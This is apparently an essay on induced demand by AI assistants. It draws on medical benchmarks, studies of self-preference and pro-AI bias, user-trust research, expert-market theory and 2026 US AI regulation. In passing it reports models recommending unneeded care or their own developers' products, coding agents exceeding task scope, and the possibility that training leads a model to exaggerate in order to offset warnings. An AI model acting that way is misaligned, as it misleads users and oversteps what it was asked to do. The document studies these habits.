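The best measurements of these habits come from medicine, because researchers can compare models with doctors on the same cases. *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* (Williams, Miao and colleagues, 2024), an early study, tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo on real notes from an American emergency department. The models and a resident physician read the same notes and decided whether each patient needed admission, imaging or antibiotics. The table shows how often the physician and each model recommended these services in 1,000 typical visits. In the last column, the prompt told GPT-4-turbo to suggest a service only if it was absolutely required.

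| Service | What the hospital did | Resident | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4-turbo, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 238 | 230 | 805 | 680 |
| Imaging | 630 | 636 | 750 | 631 |
| Antibiotics | 172 | 238 | 223 | 187 |

GPT-4-turbo would have admitted more than three times as many patients as the hospital did, but it recommended antibiotics slightly less often than the resident. In a separate sample in which 100 patients had received antibiotics, GPT-4-turbo failed to recommend them for 49 of those patients, compared with 36 for the resident. So GPT-4-turbo did not generally recommend more of everything. The hospital's decisions are an imperfect standard, since its doctors may have admitted some patients needlessly.

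The choice of standard can change the result. *A Practical Guide to the Utilization of ChatGPT in the Emergency Department* describes two small pilot studies that compared ChatGPT's imaging advice with professional guidelines. The advice was right in all 40 cases in one study and in 85 of 94 in the other.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), a larger benchmark, compares five models with physicians on the same written cases. It asked whether patients could look after themselves at home, needed to see a clinician in person, or needed a test or referral. The majority view of three physicians served as the correct answer. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than individual physicians, even though GPT-4o was slightly more accurate overall than the physicians, at 91.7% against 90.5%.

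The researchers also reworded the cases, intending to keep the medical facts the same. When the patient's description became more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points. These changes often made the models recommend even more unnecessary care. Similarly, an owner who writes that her slow site is "killing" her business might get a larger plan than one who reports the loading time, though nobody seems to have tested this.

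These models also sometimes missed care that patients needed. Under some rewordings, Qwen2.5-32B did much worse than the others at recognising who needed more than care at home, and DeepSeek-R1-32B both missed needed care and recommended unneeded care. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that developers optimise models for general helpfulness and harmlessness without considering clinical trade-offs. But they didn't compare models before and after such training, and all five models were well behind the best models of September 2026.

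The models in Avnat and colleagues' survey neglected some inexpensive and effective advice. Among services on which physicians disagreed, 38% of physicians would probably or definitely discuss diet, exercise or weight in a short visit, compared with 8.8% of the physicians the models simulated. The models had learned physicians' neglect of this advice and exaggerated it. Even so, several models chose fewer and better services than the physicians did, so their choices would add more years of life per service.

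Outside medicine, Qwen coding agents exceed the scope of a task more often than larger Claude setups do, which suggests that some habits vary between developers.

### AI products and familiar brands

A habit of recommending AI would benefit the companies that sell it. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked for advice in several fields repeatedly ranked AI options first. It also tests whether models overestimate salaries for AI jobs, in one experiment by changing only the job title. A model with such a bias might suggest that the shop owner buy an AI tool to monitor her site's speed when she needs only the caching option. But models don't favour machines in every setting. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) examines both the views that models express about algorithms and the choices they make, and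 finds that their biases are inconsistent.

Models can also favour products that share their own name. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini to rate job candidates and software associated with one model or the other. In each test, they told the model that it was either ChatGPT or Gemini. GPT-4o gave significantly higher ratings to whatever matched its assigned identity in all 12 of its tests, and Gemini did so in 8 of 12.

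Here the preference largely followed the name the prompt gave the model. It therefore looks more like a learned association between "my own" and "good" than a tendency to serve the developer's interests, which would favour the developer's product whatever the model was called. The distinction helps users very little, because developers normally tell a model its real name, so either tendency would favour their products. A developer that noticed the habit would also have a financial reason not to correct it.

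Some preferences affect a model's recommendations only when it has little other information. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested three commercial models and found that well-known brands completely dominated their recommendations when the products looked identical. Any information about quality removed this advantage, and the products' characteristics then explained 82% of the variation in rankings. A website owner who says only that her site is slow may therefore get the model's default advice, and adding her server settings could change what it recommends.

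### Error in one direction

One could object that a habit of recommending more is ordinary error if there is no motive behind it. Nobody gains from the needless admissions in the emergency study, and a model that recommends them may just be bad at medicine.

Errors increase demand when they lean toward recommending more. In the study, GPT-4-turbo with the stricter prompt recommended imaging for 128 patients who hadn't received it and missed 127 who had. These errors would have hurt patients, but they almost cancelled out, so they created no additional demand. For admissions, the same prompt produced 447 needless recommendations and 5 omissions, and demand nearly tripled.

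Suppose an assistant's advice exceeds what each owner needs by b stages of work on average, with a random error of standard deviation σ. Across N owners, the total excess is about

N·b ± σ·√N.

If b is a tenth of a stage and σ is 2 stages, the excess for 100 owners is 10 ± 20 stages, which is indistinguishable from chance. For a million owners it is 100,000 ± 2,000 stages. A habit too small for any user or modest test to detect can therefore create a lot of unneeded work, and the habit may be visible only in the developer's logs.

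Doctors' errors are less uniform, which gives patients some protection. If 24% of physicians are cowboys and a patient consults three at random, the chance that at least two are cowboys is

3 × 0.24² × 0.76 + 0.24³ ≈ 15%.

Asking the same model three times doesn't correct for a habit of recommending more, because all three answers come from the same habit. Gourabathina and colleagues asked each model three times and took the majority answer, and the unnecessary recommendations remained. Asking a model from another developer may not help much either. In Avnat and colleagues' survey, all seven models, which came from three vendors, broadly followed the physicians' priorities, and each model's answers varied less than the physicians' did.

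Recommending too much may still be the right policy. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4-turbo would have admitted 489 more patients unnecessarily than the resident, but it would have missed 86 fewer who needed admission. If missing one such patient is worse than admitting about six unnecessarily, GPT-4-turbo's advice was better than the resident's. We need to know what informed patients would think of that tradeoff before we call its caution a harmful habit.

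It also matters whether the assistant can identify a smaller remedy. To test this, researchers can give it the same information about the site in two conversations, asking for a plan in the first and for the smallest repair that would work in the second. If it never finds the caching option, it has misdiagnosed the fault. If it consistently proposes a rebuild in the first conversation but finds the caching option in the second, it is recommending more work than it can tell is needed. That is induced demand by the informed-client benchmark, whether or not anyone gains. McGuire's definition would exclude it unless the model also had a view of the owner's interests and acted against it.

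### Retraining a model and re-educating a profession

Australia banned commissions for financial advisers in 2012, and Britain followed in 2013. Linnainmaa and colleagues argue that such bans improve advice less than policymakers hope, because advisers who invest their own money badly will keep giving the same advice. In the formula, a ban removes m/c and leaves b. Similarly, if an AI developer stops selling advertisements or charging by the token, its income changes, but the assistant keeps the same habits because its parameters have not changed.

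A profession's beliefs change slowly. Many of the Canadian advisers had already bought last year's winners as clients, before they became advisers, and their habits hardly changed over their careers. Doctors are somewhat more adaptable. Cutler and colleagues cite research showing that cardiologists who move to a region with a different style of treatment adjust to it, but a whole profession can't be changed this way.

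A developer can change the advice that all its users get by retraining one model. The developer can run the old and new versions on the same thousand cases, count the unneeded recommendations each makes, and withdraw the new version if it makes more. A medical school can't test a course this way because it has no identical copies of the same doctor. But a bad correction to a model also reaches all its users at once, whereas a bad course affects only the doctors who take it.

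The easiest correction is to make the model recommend less of everything, but it may then miss more patients who need imaging. Between two of the prompts in the emergency study, GPT-4-turbo's needless imaging recommendations fell from 188 to 112, while the number of patients it missed rose from 68 to 149. Retraining could have the same effect if the developer rewarded only restraint. To avoid this, the developer has to train the model on patients who need a scan as well as similar ones who don't, and penalise both missed and needless recommendations.

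Training also requires someone to supply the right answers, and experts who do so can pass on their own habits. Most of the cardiologists in Cutler and colleagues' study recommended a defibrillator for the 75-year-old with heart failure, although the guidelines advised against it. A developer that trained a model on their answer would have taught it to make the same recommendation. For a slow website, the developer can test both remedies on copies of the site instead of relying on opinion. Nobody can run that kind of test on a heart patient, so a medical model has to learn from clinical trials, which usually report what works for the average patient.

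## User trust and the difficulty of checking advice

Whatever pushes an assistant towards proposing a rebuild, no unneeded work follows until the shop owner agrees to it. Suppose she accepts a share t of the unneeded services an adviser proposes. He proposes b + m/c of them, where b is his sincere error, m his margin on each service, and c the cost to him of exaggerating. She therefore orders

t·(b + m/c).

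If b and m are both zero, she orders no unneeded work, however much she trusts him. If b is 2 and m is zero, she orders one unneeded service when she accepts half of his proposals and two when she accepts them all. Trust therefore lets the other causes lead to unneeded orders, but it doesn't by itself lead an adviser to induce demand.

Trust can also affect what an adviser proposes, because he risks little by exaggerating if his clients never check his work. But this lower risk matters only if he profits from the extra work he recommends.

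### When expert markets stay honest

The economists Dulleck and Kerschbamer reach a similar conclusion about human experts, that "asymmetric information alone cannot explain experts' cheating". They infer this from a proof that experts in their model stay honest under three conditions. Customers must be alike, with the same chance of having a big problem and the same benefit from a repair. Customers must also be committed to buying from whoever diagnoses the problem. Finally, either the expert must be liable for doing too small a repair, or customers must be able to verify which repair they got.

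The proof depends on what customers can infer from posted prices. In Erlei's laboratory game, the two treatments cost 2 and 6 points, a solved problem is worth 10 points, and the problem is big half the time. Assume there is only one expert, diagnosis is free, and customers can verify the treatment. If the expensive treatment has the higher margin, customers expect to get it whatever is wrong with them. They will pay at most 10 for it, so the expert earns 4. If the cheap treatment has the higher margin, customers expect to get that one, which fails half the time. They will pay at most 5, so the expert earns 3. If the margins are equal, customers can believe the diagnosis because they can see that the expert has no reason to cheat. Honesty is then her most profitable policy, earning her an average of 6, which is the 10 points for a solved problem minus the average treatment cost of 4.

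If customers can't verify the treatment but the expert is liable for doing too little, a single price for every repair has the same effect. A customer who pays the same for an adjustment as for a new engine can't be overcharged.

| Condition | What it prevents | Does it hold for assistants? |
|---|---|---|
| Similar customers | Price discrimination | No |
| Commitment to the diagnosing expert | Paying for several diagnoses | Rarely for advice, more often once an assistant has access to the client's systems |
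| Liability for too small a repair | Undertreatment | Depends on the law and the contract |
| Verifiable treatment | Overcharging | Often for software, less often for other advice |

Users of assistants differ from one another. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, when customers differ in how likely they are to have a big problem, a monopolist sells honest diagnosis to those who probably have a small one and sells everyone else the big repair without a proper diagnosis. Customers also differ in expertise. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a taxi driver has a reason to take a detour only if he thinks his passenger is a stranger to the city. An assistant can similarly judge a user's expertise from her wording.

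It may seem odd that tying customers to one expert helps. With a single price, people with small problems subsidise people with big ones. If a second diagnosis is cheap, a rival can attract the first group by selling only small repairs at a lower price. Customers then try the cheap expert first, and those with big problems end up paying for two diagnoses. In the model, this can happen when a diagnosis costs less than

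(6 − 2) × (1 − 0.5) = 2 points,

which is the difference in treatment costs multiplied by the share of small problems. A second diagnosis from another assistant costs almost nothing, so users are not committed, but the waste is also almost nothing.

A user becomes more closely tied to an assistant that does the work itself. After a month of working on the owner's server, an assistant has information about the server's settings that a rival would have to gather from scratch. Darby and Karni made the same point about car repairs, which are easier while the transmission is already open.

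Liability in this model covers only repairs that are too small, so it does not prevent an unneeded rebuild, though actual law may go further. Verifiability is easier with software than in a garage because a coding agent can record every file it changes. But that record helps only a user who can understand it, just as a box of replaced parts helps only a customer who can tell an oil filter from an air filter.

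Even if all the conditions held, the theorem would be of little use for understanding assistants. Customers can use a garage's posted prices to work out what it gains, but users have no price list showing what an assistant's training rewarded. The theorem also assumes that an indifferent expert is honest, and an assistant with a trained habit of recommending more would violate that assumption.

### Patients who are doctors

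If trust matters because clients can't check advice, clients who can check it should be harder to exploit. In *Physicians Treating Physicians* (2016), Johnson and Rehavi tested this by comparing mothers who were physicians with similar mothers who weren't, using birth records from California and Texas. The physicians were almost 10% less likely to have a Caesarean. If 30% of the other mothers had one, for example, about 27% of the physicians would. Only a quarter of the difference arose because the physicians chose different hospitals or obstetricians, and the rest reflected different treatment by similar doctors.

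The researchers also used the fact that some Californian hospitals belong to health maintenance organisations, which provide care to members for a fixed premium and so give doctors different financial incentives. The difference in incentives had a large effect on how often other mothers had Caesareans, but hardly any on how often mothers who were physicians had them. In the formula, a change in m makes little difference when the patient is well informed, because c is high or t is low. The incentive seems to have a large effect only when the patient is poorly informed, which is what we would expect if ignorance is a condition for induced demand and not a driver of it.

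KAZU (2013), a public radio station, reported that physician mothers and other mothers had scheduled Caesareans equally often, which is hard to explain if physicians simply like surgery less. The difference in their overall rates therefore came from unscheduled operations, where a mother has little time to question the advice. Physicians also had better health outcomes, so they don't seem to have missed operations they needed. Johnson thought it unlikely that obstetricians were aware of how the incentives affected them.

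Knowing the field protects a client less when the client and adviser share a mistake. The Canadian financial advisers knew their field, yet they bought the same expensive funds as their clients. Similarly, a web designer who believes that old sites need rebuilding would accept an assistant's plan to rebuild her own site.

### How people judge an answer they can't check

Most users have no such expertise and must judge an answer by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well they do this. In the experiments, 301 Americans read a model's answers and explanations for exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers.

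A useful estimate of whether an answer is correct should usually be higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75 to 78% of the time. Estimates from people who read the models' ordinary explanations were higher for the right answer about 59 to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about their reliability that their explanations didn't convey.

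Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging the answers. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Across the experiments, people passed the test 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% when given only the answer and the model's stated confidence, a difference too small to matter. A plan for a six-stage rebuild is longer than directions for switching on caching, so the owner may trust it more just because of its length. This adds to the effect of raters preferring long answers during training.

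On the exam questions, participants also chose their own answers after seeing the model's. They agreed with it 82% of the time, although the models were right only about half the time. Their trust was fairly sensible, because they had nothing better to rely on. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The owner is in much the same position when she reads about database migration.

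The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. Current models would make fewer mistakes on them. But a more accurate model might not help the owner much, because she needs to know whether the work is necessary. An assistant can be justifiably certain that a rebuild will make her site fast even if she doesn't need one.

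### What users hand over

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs of excessive trust. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, replace her value judgements with the assistant's, or lead her to act against her own values. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and in a validation sample over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The table gives the approximate rates that Anthropic published with the study.

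| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort users' beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in some fields, at about 8% of conversations about relationships and 5% of those about health. Some users asked what to do at every step and accepted detailed plans for medical treatment, legal matters or money. In a few cases, the conversation showed that the user had acted on the advice. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it.

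According to Anthropic, these users gave up their judgement voluntarily rather than being passively manipulated, and Claude went along with it. This fits the view that trust is a condition for induced demand. However, Anthropic was studying its own product, and its researchers usually couldn't see what the users did afterwards or know what they would have decided by themselves.

The rates don't measure inducement. A user who asks Claude to write every message to her boyfriend may be delegating too much, but Claude hasn't persuaded her to ask for more than she would want if informed. The study would also miss the needless rebuild, because it screened out purely technical conversations and counted help with technical tasks as harmless. Its near-zero rate for software development therefore isn't evidence that assistants rarely recommend unneeded work there.

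Users' trust could strengthen a cause of induced demand if developers train on user ratings, because the training would reward the assistant for telling trusting users what to do. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when the conversation showed that the user had acted against her values or adopted judgements that weren't hers, but still above average when she had adopted false beliefs.

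In one test, Anthropic's own reward model did not amplify the raters' preference for disempowering answers, but it didn't make such answers less common either. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft 32 answers to each. They then used the reward model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to choose the best draft for each prompt. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as the drafts in general.

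### What makes an assistant easier or harder to check

A patient who doubts her surgeon has to tell him so in person, and she may wait weeks for a second appointment. The shop owner can ask an assistant repeatedly whether she really needs a new host without embarrassing herself or annoying anyone. She can also start a new conversation, describe the same fault as a server engineer would, and see whether the assistant recommends less work. A patient can't test her doctor this way because he would recognize her.

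Sharma and colleagues found that users in the flagged conversations rarely tested claims against reality or argued with the assistant's moral verdicts, though they resisted its instructions somewhat more often. The figures probably understate how often users in general push back, because a conversation in which the user argues is less likely to be flagged.

Other features of assistants make users less likely to check. An assistant may remember that the owner worries about losing customers and has money left in her budget, and it can fit its proposal to both. It also advises on many subjects, and users may carry their trust from one to another, which they don't usually do with a human professional. If the assistant was right about her tax form last week, the owner may trust it about her server today, although being right about one is weak evidence that it will be right about the other.

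The owner may also take the assistant's plan at face value because she thinks it earns nothing from a rebuild. Customers know that a garage earns money from repairs, and many discount its advice for that reason. If she doesn't do the same with the assistant, she would be overlooking its trained habits and the margins of its developer or operator. In the formula, an adviser with a small b and a client who accepts everything can produce more unneeded work than an adviser with a large margin whom nobody believes.

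### Second opinions from another model

The easiest way to check an assistant's advice is to ask another assistant, but this works only if the second one makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models answering harder questions, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

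Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A user who picks the two best assistants from different developers may therefore get less independent advice than she expects.

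Suppose two assistants are each wrong on 20% of questions, and each question has one right answer and three wrong ones. The owner asks both assistants a question, and they agree.

| Assumption about their mistakes | Both right | Same wrong answer | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, wrong answers chosen at random | 64% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Independent, but 60% of shared mistakes match | 64% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
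| Each is wrong half the time when the other is, and 60% of shared mistakes match | 70% | 6% | 7.9% |

The 60% comes from Kim and colleagues, but the other figures are illustrative. When the assistants agree, the chance of error falls from 20% to about 8%, but it would fall to 2% if their mistakes were unrelated. Agreement is weaker evidence when the owner asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether she needs a rebuild, because two mistaken assistants must then give the same wrong answer. On the last row's assumptions, an agreed answer to such a question would be wrong 10/(70 + 10) = 12.5% of the time.

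A second opinion is more useful for warning her of a possible error than for confirming that the first answer is right. Under the same assumptions for four-answer questions, the two assistants disagree on 24 of every 100 questions, and the first assistant is wrong on 14 of those 24. Disagreement therefore raises the chance that the first assistant is wrong from 20% to 58%, which is a good reason for her to stop before ordering anything.

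How the owner asks the second assistant probably matters too. Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models' answers. The graders gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake. The owner would do better to give the second assistant her server settings and the symptoms, but not the first assistant's plan, and then compare the two diagnoses.

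Exam questions can't show whether models err in the same direction when they recommend work. If two developers trained their models on signals that favour large projects, their assistants might both propose a rebuild. Different vendors' models gave similar answers in the survey on preventive care, which is some reason to expect this. A test on a copy of the site doesn't depend on the models' judgment, and here it takes ten minutes.

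### Warning labels

A developer could instead warn users that an assistant makes mistakes or that somebody profits from its advice. Experiments with human advisers suggest that such warnings can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were accurate, and others if the estimates were high. Those paid for high estimates exaggerated, and they exaggerated more when the estimators knew how they were paid. Estimators who knew this discounted the advice, but not enough, and they earned less than those who hadn't been told.

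The advisers' reaction need not carry over to assistants. A person may feel freer to exaggerate after giving a warning, or may exaggerate to offset the skepticism they expect it to cause. A model can't react to a label printed by the developer under the chat window, because the label doesn't enter the conversation. Training could still lead the model to exaggerate in a way that offsets the label's effect. If a label made owners accept half as many stages and the developer rewarded accepted stages, versions of the model that proposed more stages would score higher.

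The clients' reaction is more likely to carry over. In Salvi and colleagues' experiments, revealing which books had sponsors changed few readers' minds. The owner would also have to guess how much to discount the advice. A label that is the same on every answer wouldn't help her, because it would lower her confidence in both a needless redesign and a necessary security repair.

Warnings that vary with the answer work better. When Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model that worded each explanation to match its confidence, people became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Their answers to the exam questions didn't improve, because recognising a doubtful answer didn't tell them the right one. The shop owner could do more with such a warning, because if the assistant told her that it hadn't checked whether caching was on, she could ask it to check before she ordered a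 rebuild.

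## Licensing, audits and duties of loyalty

Patients who can't judge a dentist's advice can at least check that the dentist has a licence. The state has examined the dentist's training and can stop the dentist from practising, so patients don't have to investigate these things themselves. AI assistants don't need a licence to advise people about websites, but by late 2026 several American states had adopted some elements of licensing for AI.

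### The parts of a licence

| Function | Counterpart for an assistant | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Tests before release | They show competence, not restraint |
| Limits on practice | A list of permitted tasks | People use general assistants for almost anything |
| Continuing duties | Logs, repeated tests, incident reports | Developers change models after approval |
| Discipline and revocation | Fines, removal of tasks, withdrawal of the model | A withdrawal affects every user at once |

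Examination candidates know they are being watched and gain nothing by recommending too much. A web designer could pass by recommending caching and still sell her clients rebuilds they don't need. Tests of AI systems can also miss excessive recommendations. When Doctronic, a health technology company, applied to renew prescriptions by AI in Utah, it cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its system's treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. This is evidence of competence, but if the clinicians prescribed too much, a system that copied them would score just as well.

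Limits on practice work best for narrow tasks. Utah lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, but not start a new drug or change a treatment plan, so the service can't create demand for a drug the patient never took. A similar list would make a general assistant nearly useless to the shop owner, because nobody knows what kind of fault she needs fixed until the assistant has looked.

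Continuing duties are designed for a licence holder who remains much the same person, but a developer can replace a model overnight. In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic promises regular updates and training that takes clinical outcomes into account, so the system running after a year may differ from the one physicians checked at the start. Regulators could require a new test for each version. They would also have to cover changes to the system prompt, since a few lines about sponsors changed which flights models recommended.

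When a dentist loses his licence, his patients can see other dentists. But withdrawing a model takes it from all its users, including those it served well, so a regulator may hesitate to do it. The regulator could instead remove one task from the model's list of permitted tasks, or order the developer to restore an earlier version, as OpenAI chose to do with GPT-4o.

Discipline also works by deterrence. In the model of the inducing expert, let π be the chance that a licensing board detects an unneeded service and L the expert's loss if it does. His margin falls from m to m − πL, and he induces

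i* = (m − πL)/c

services. With a margin of 40, a conscience parameter of 20 and a loss of 1,000, he induces 1.5 services if the chance of detection is 1%, and none if it is 4%. For a credence good the chance is usually close to zero, because the client has no reason to complain. A model has no livelihood to lose, so any penalty has to deter the developer.

### A healthy patient and 180 dentists

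A licence evidently doesn't prevent inducement, since most of the doctors in the research on induced demand had one. The clearest demonstration is a study of dentists. *Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2017) sent one man in his twenties to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the Swiss canton of Zurich. He had a spot of decay that hadn't gone through the enamel, and he brought the same X-ray to every visit. Swiss guidelines advise against filling such a spot, and four reference dentists independently agreed that he should keep brushing and have it checked in a year. The study therefore counted any recommendation of a filling as overtreatment.

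Fifty of the 180 dentists, or 28%, recommended at least one filling. Their cost estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs, about 550 dollars at the time. They proposed between one and six fillings each, and together they named at least 13 different teeth.

The country in which a dentist had qualified made no significant difference, but busier dentists were less likely to overtreat. Dentists who recommended fillings could offer an appointment after 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for the others. A dentist with free appointments gives up no other work by filling a healthy tooth. The 39% of dentists who displayed their price level in the practice, as Swiss rules require, were roughly 16 percentage points less likely to overtreat. Perhaps the same dentists obey both the display rule and the treatment guidelines, in which case forcing the others to display their price level wouldn't improve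 their advice.

The patient wore a good suit and an expensive watch on half the visits and dressed as a student on the other half. On half the visits in each outfit, he mentioned that he had sent his X-ray to a website where dentists give free opinions. The table shows how often dentists recommended a filling in each group of 45 visits.

| Patient's appearance | Ordinary visit | Mentioned the website |
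|---|---|---|
| Student | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| Wealthier | 20.0% | 26.7% |

On ordinary visits, the wealthier-looking patient received significantly fewer recommendations. Mentioning the website made no significant difference, though groups of 45 are too small to rule out an effect.

Some of the fillings may have been honest mistakes. But the reference dentists found the case very easy to diagnose, and if mistakes were the only cause, the patient's clothes shouldn't have mattered. An entry test would probably have excluded few of these dentists, because they could presumably have read the X-ray correctly in an exam.

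### What the laws of 2026 check

Illinois has the strictest audit rule. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law on July 6, 2026. It goes further than the laws of California and New York by making large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement applies to frontier model developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a shift from describing safety procedures to proving that they work.

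MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* describes an auditor who checks whether the developer follows its own published framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. The framework covers catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, internal governance and the developer's own use of its models, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), but not induced demand. A developer could therefore pass every audit even if its assistant recommended a rebuild to every owner of a slow website, whether or not they needed one.

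The penalties would also be a weak deterrent to induced demand. According to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, they are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can enforce them. A developer that earned five cents from each of 100 million unneeded requests would gain $5 million, so even the certainty of a $1 million fine wouldn't deter it.

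California enacted two related laws on September 9, 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations, and MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) describes its subject as third-party assessment of potential safety risks. AB 1405 provides for the registration of AI auditors. The March 2026 version, summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, also banned conflicts of interest and had the state handle reports of misconduct. Such rules make sense because auditors sell a credence good too. An auditor who depends on a developer's fees may be lenient to keep the contract, or find reasons for more auditing.

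Neither law targets unnecessary recommendations, but AB 1405 could later help measure them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) explains that an early version set minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute. If the final law works the same way and California later ordered tests for unneeded advice, the state would already have rules for the people running them.

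Medical-device authorization addresses the problem more directly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates whether a device is safe and effective for its intended use. For a diagnostic device, this normally includes checking how often it flags healthy people, which is one source of unneeded treatment. The agency can also approve planned changes in advance, which partly solves the problem of models that change. But a general assistant whose developer claims no medical purpose usually falls outside this system. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, the FDA says it hasn't authorized any AI chatbot and intends to take a restrained approach.

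In 2025, Illinois and Nevada restricted AI therapy. Illinois reserves therapy for licensed professionals, who may use AI for administrative and supporting work but can't leave treatment decisions to it, and Nevada's limits are similar. These laws prevent a chatbot from selling unneeded therapy itself, but they don't prevent an assistant from sending a healthy person to a human therapist. Utah allows mental-health chatbots but requires them to identify advertisements, and it restricts the use of conversations to target ads. These rules address advertising, one way developers can profit, regardless of what the chatbot recommends.

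### Utah's prescription trial

Utah has gone further than other states by letting an AI system take part in decisions that normally require a prescriber's licence. The system, run by Doctronic, began service in January 2026. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires physicians to review each prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review each renewal afterwards, and from then on they check 5 to 10% of renewals each month. This resembles a medical residency, in which supervision loosens with experience. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, which is much easier than revoking a doctor's licence.

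The state's medical licensing board had little say in this. Eleven of its 14 members asked for the trial to stop, but the Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every decision. That remained true in July, according to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions*. About three months into the trial, an update to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet.

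A renewal is unneeded if the patient would stop taking the drug if she knew what a good doctor knows. The trial can catch some of these cases because Doctronic has to report how often physicians agree with the AI's approvals and, separately, with its refusals. When a physician rejects an approval, it may be because the patient no longer needs the drug. But Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If they do so out of habit, their agreement is weak evidence that she needs the drug.

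The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) comes closest to requiring a check for unnecessary treatment. It proposes that patients who take any of three anti-clotting drugs see a physician after about 90 days. The physician would test their kidney function and reassess whether the reason for the drug still applies, with further reviews twice a year. The reviews are meant to prevent bleeding, but they would also identify patients who should have stopped taking the drug. Doctronic's chatbot already asks what a drug is for and whether it is working, and the memorandum would add a decision by a physician who can examine the patient.

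The agreement also prohibits Doctronic from using patients' data for advertising. It doesn't cover the company's other services, however, which include video visits with a physician for 39 dollars. A chatbot that recommended too many of those visits could bring in money without affecting the figures from the trial. (Nothing suggests that Doctronic's does.)

Later trials leave more room for inducement. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three that the state announced on October 5, 2026. In one, a system from Nolla Health will prescribe certain drugs for mild to moderate acne. Patients may not have been taking anything before, so the system can recommend a treatment that no doctor has thought necessary for them. This makes agreement with a reviewing physician more important, and the state would learn more if it also reported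 how many patients received no prescription.

### Licensing an AI system as a practitioner

Some people want to replace such temporary exemptions with a licence. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told reporters that Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". He doesn't oppose AI prescribing but thinks it should meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. The Insider reports that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states are preparing bills to license medical AI services, and that many of the bills are based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorizes it and the FDA has cleared or approved it.

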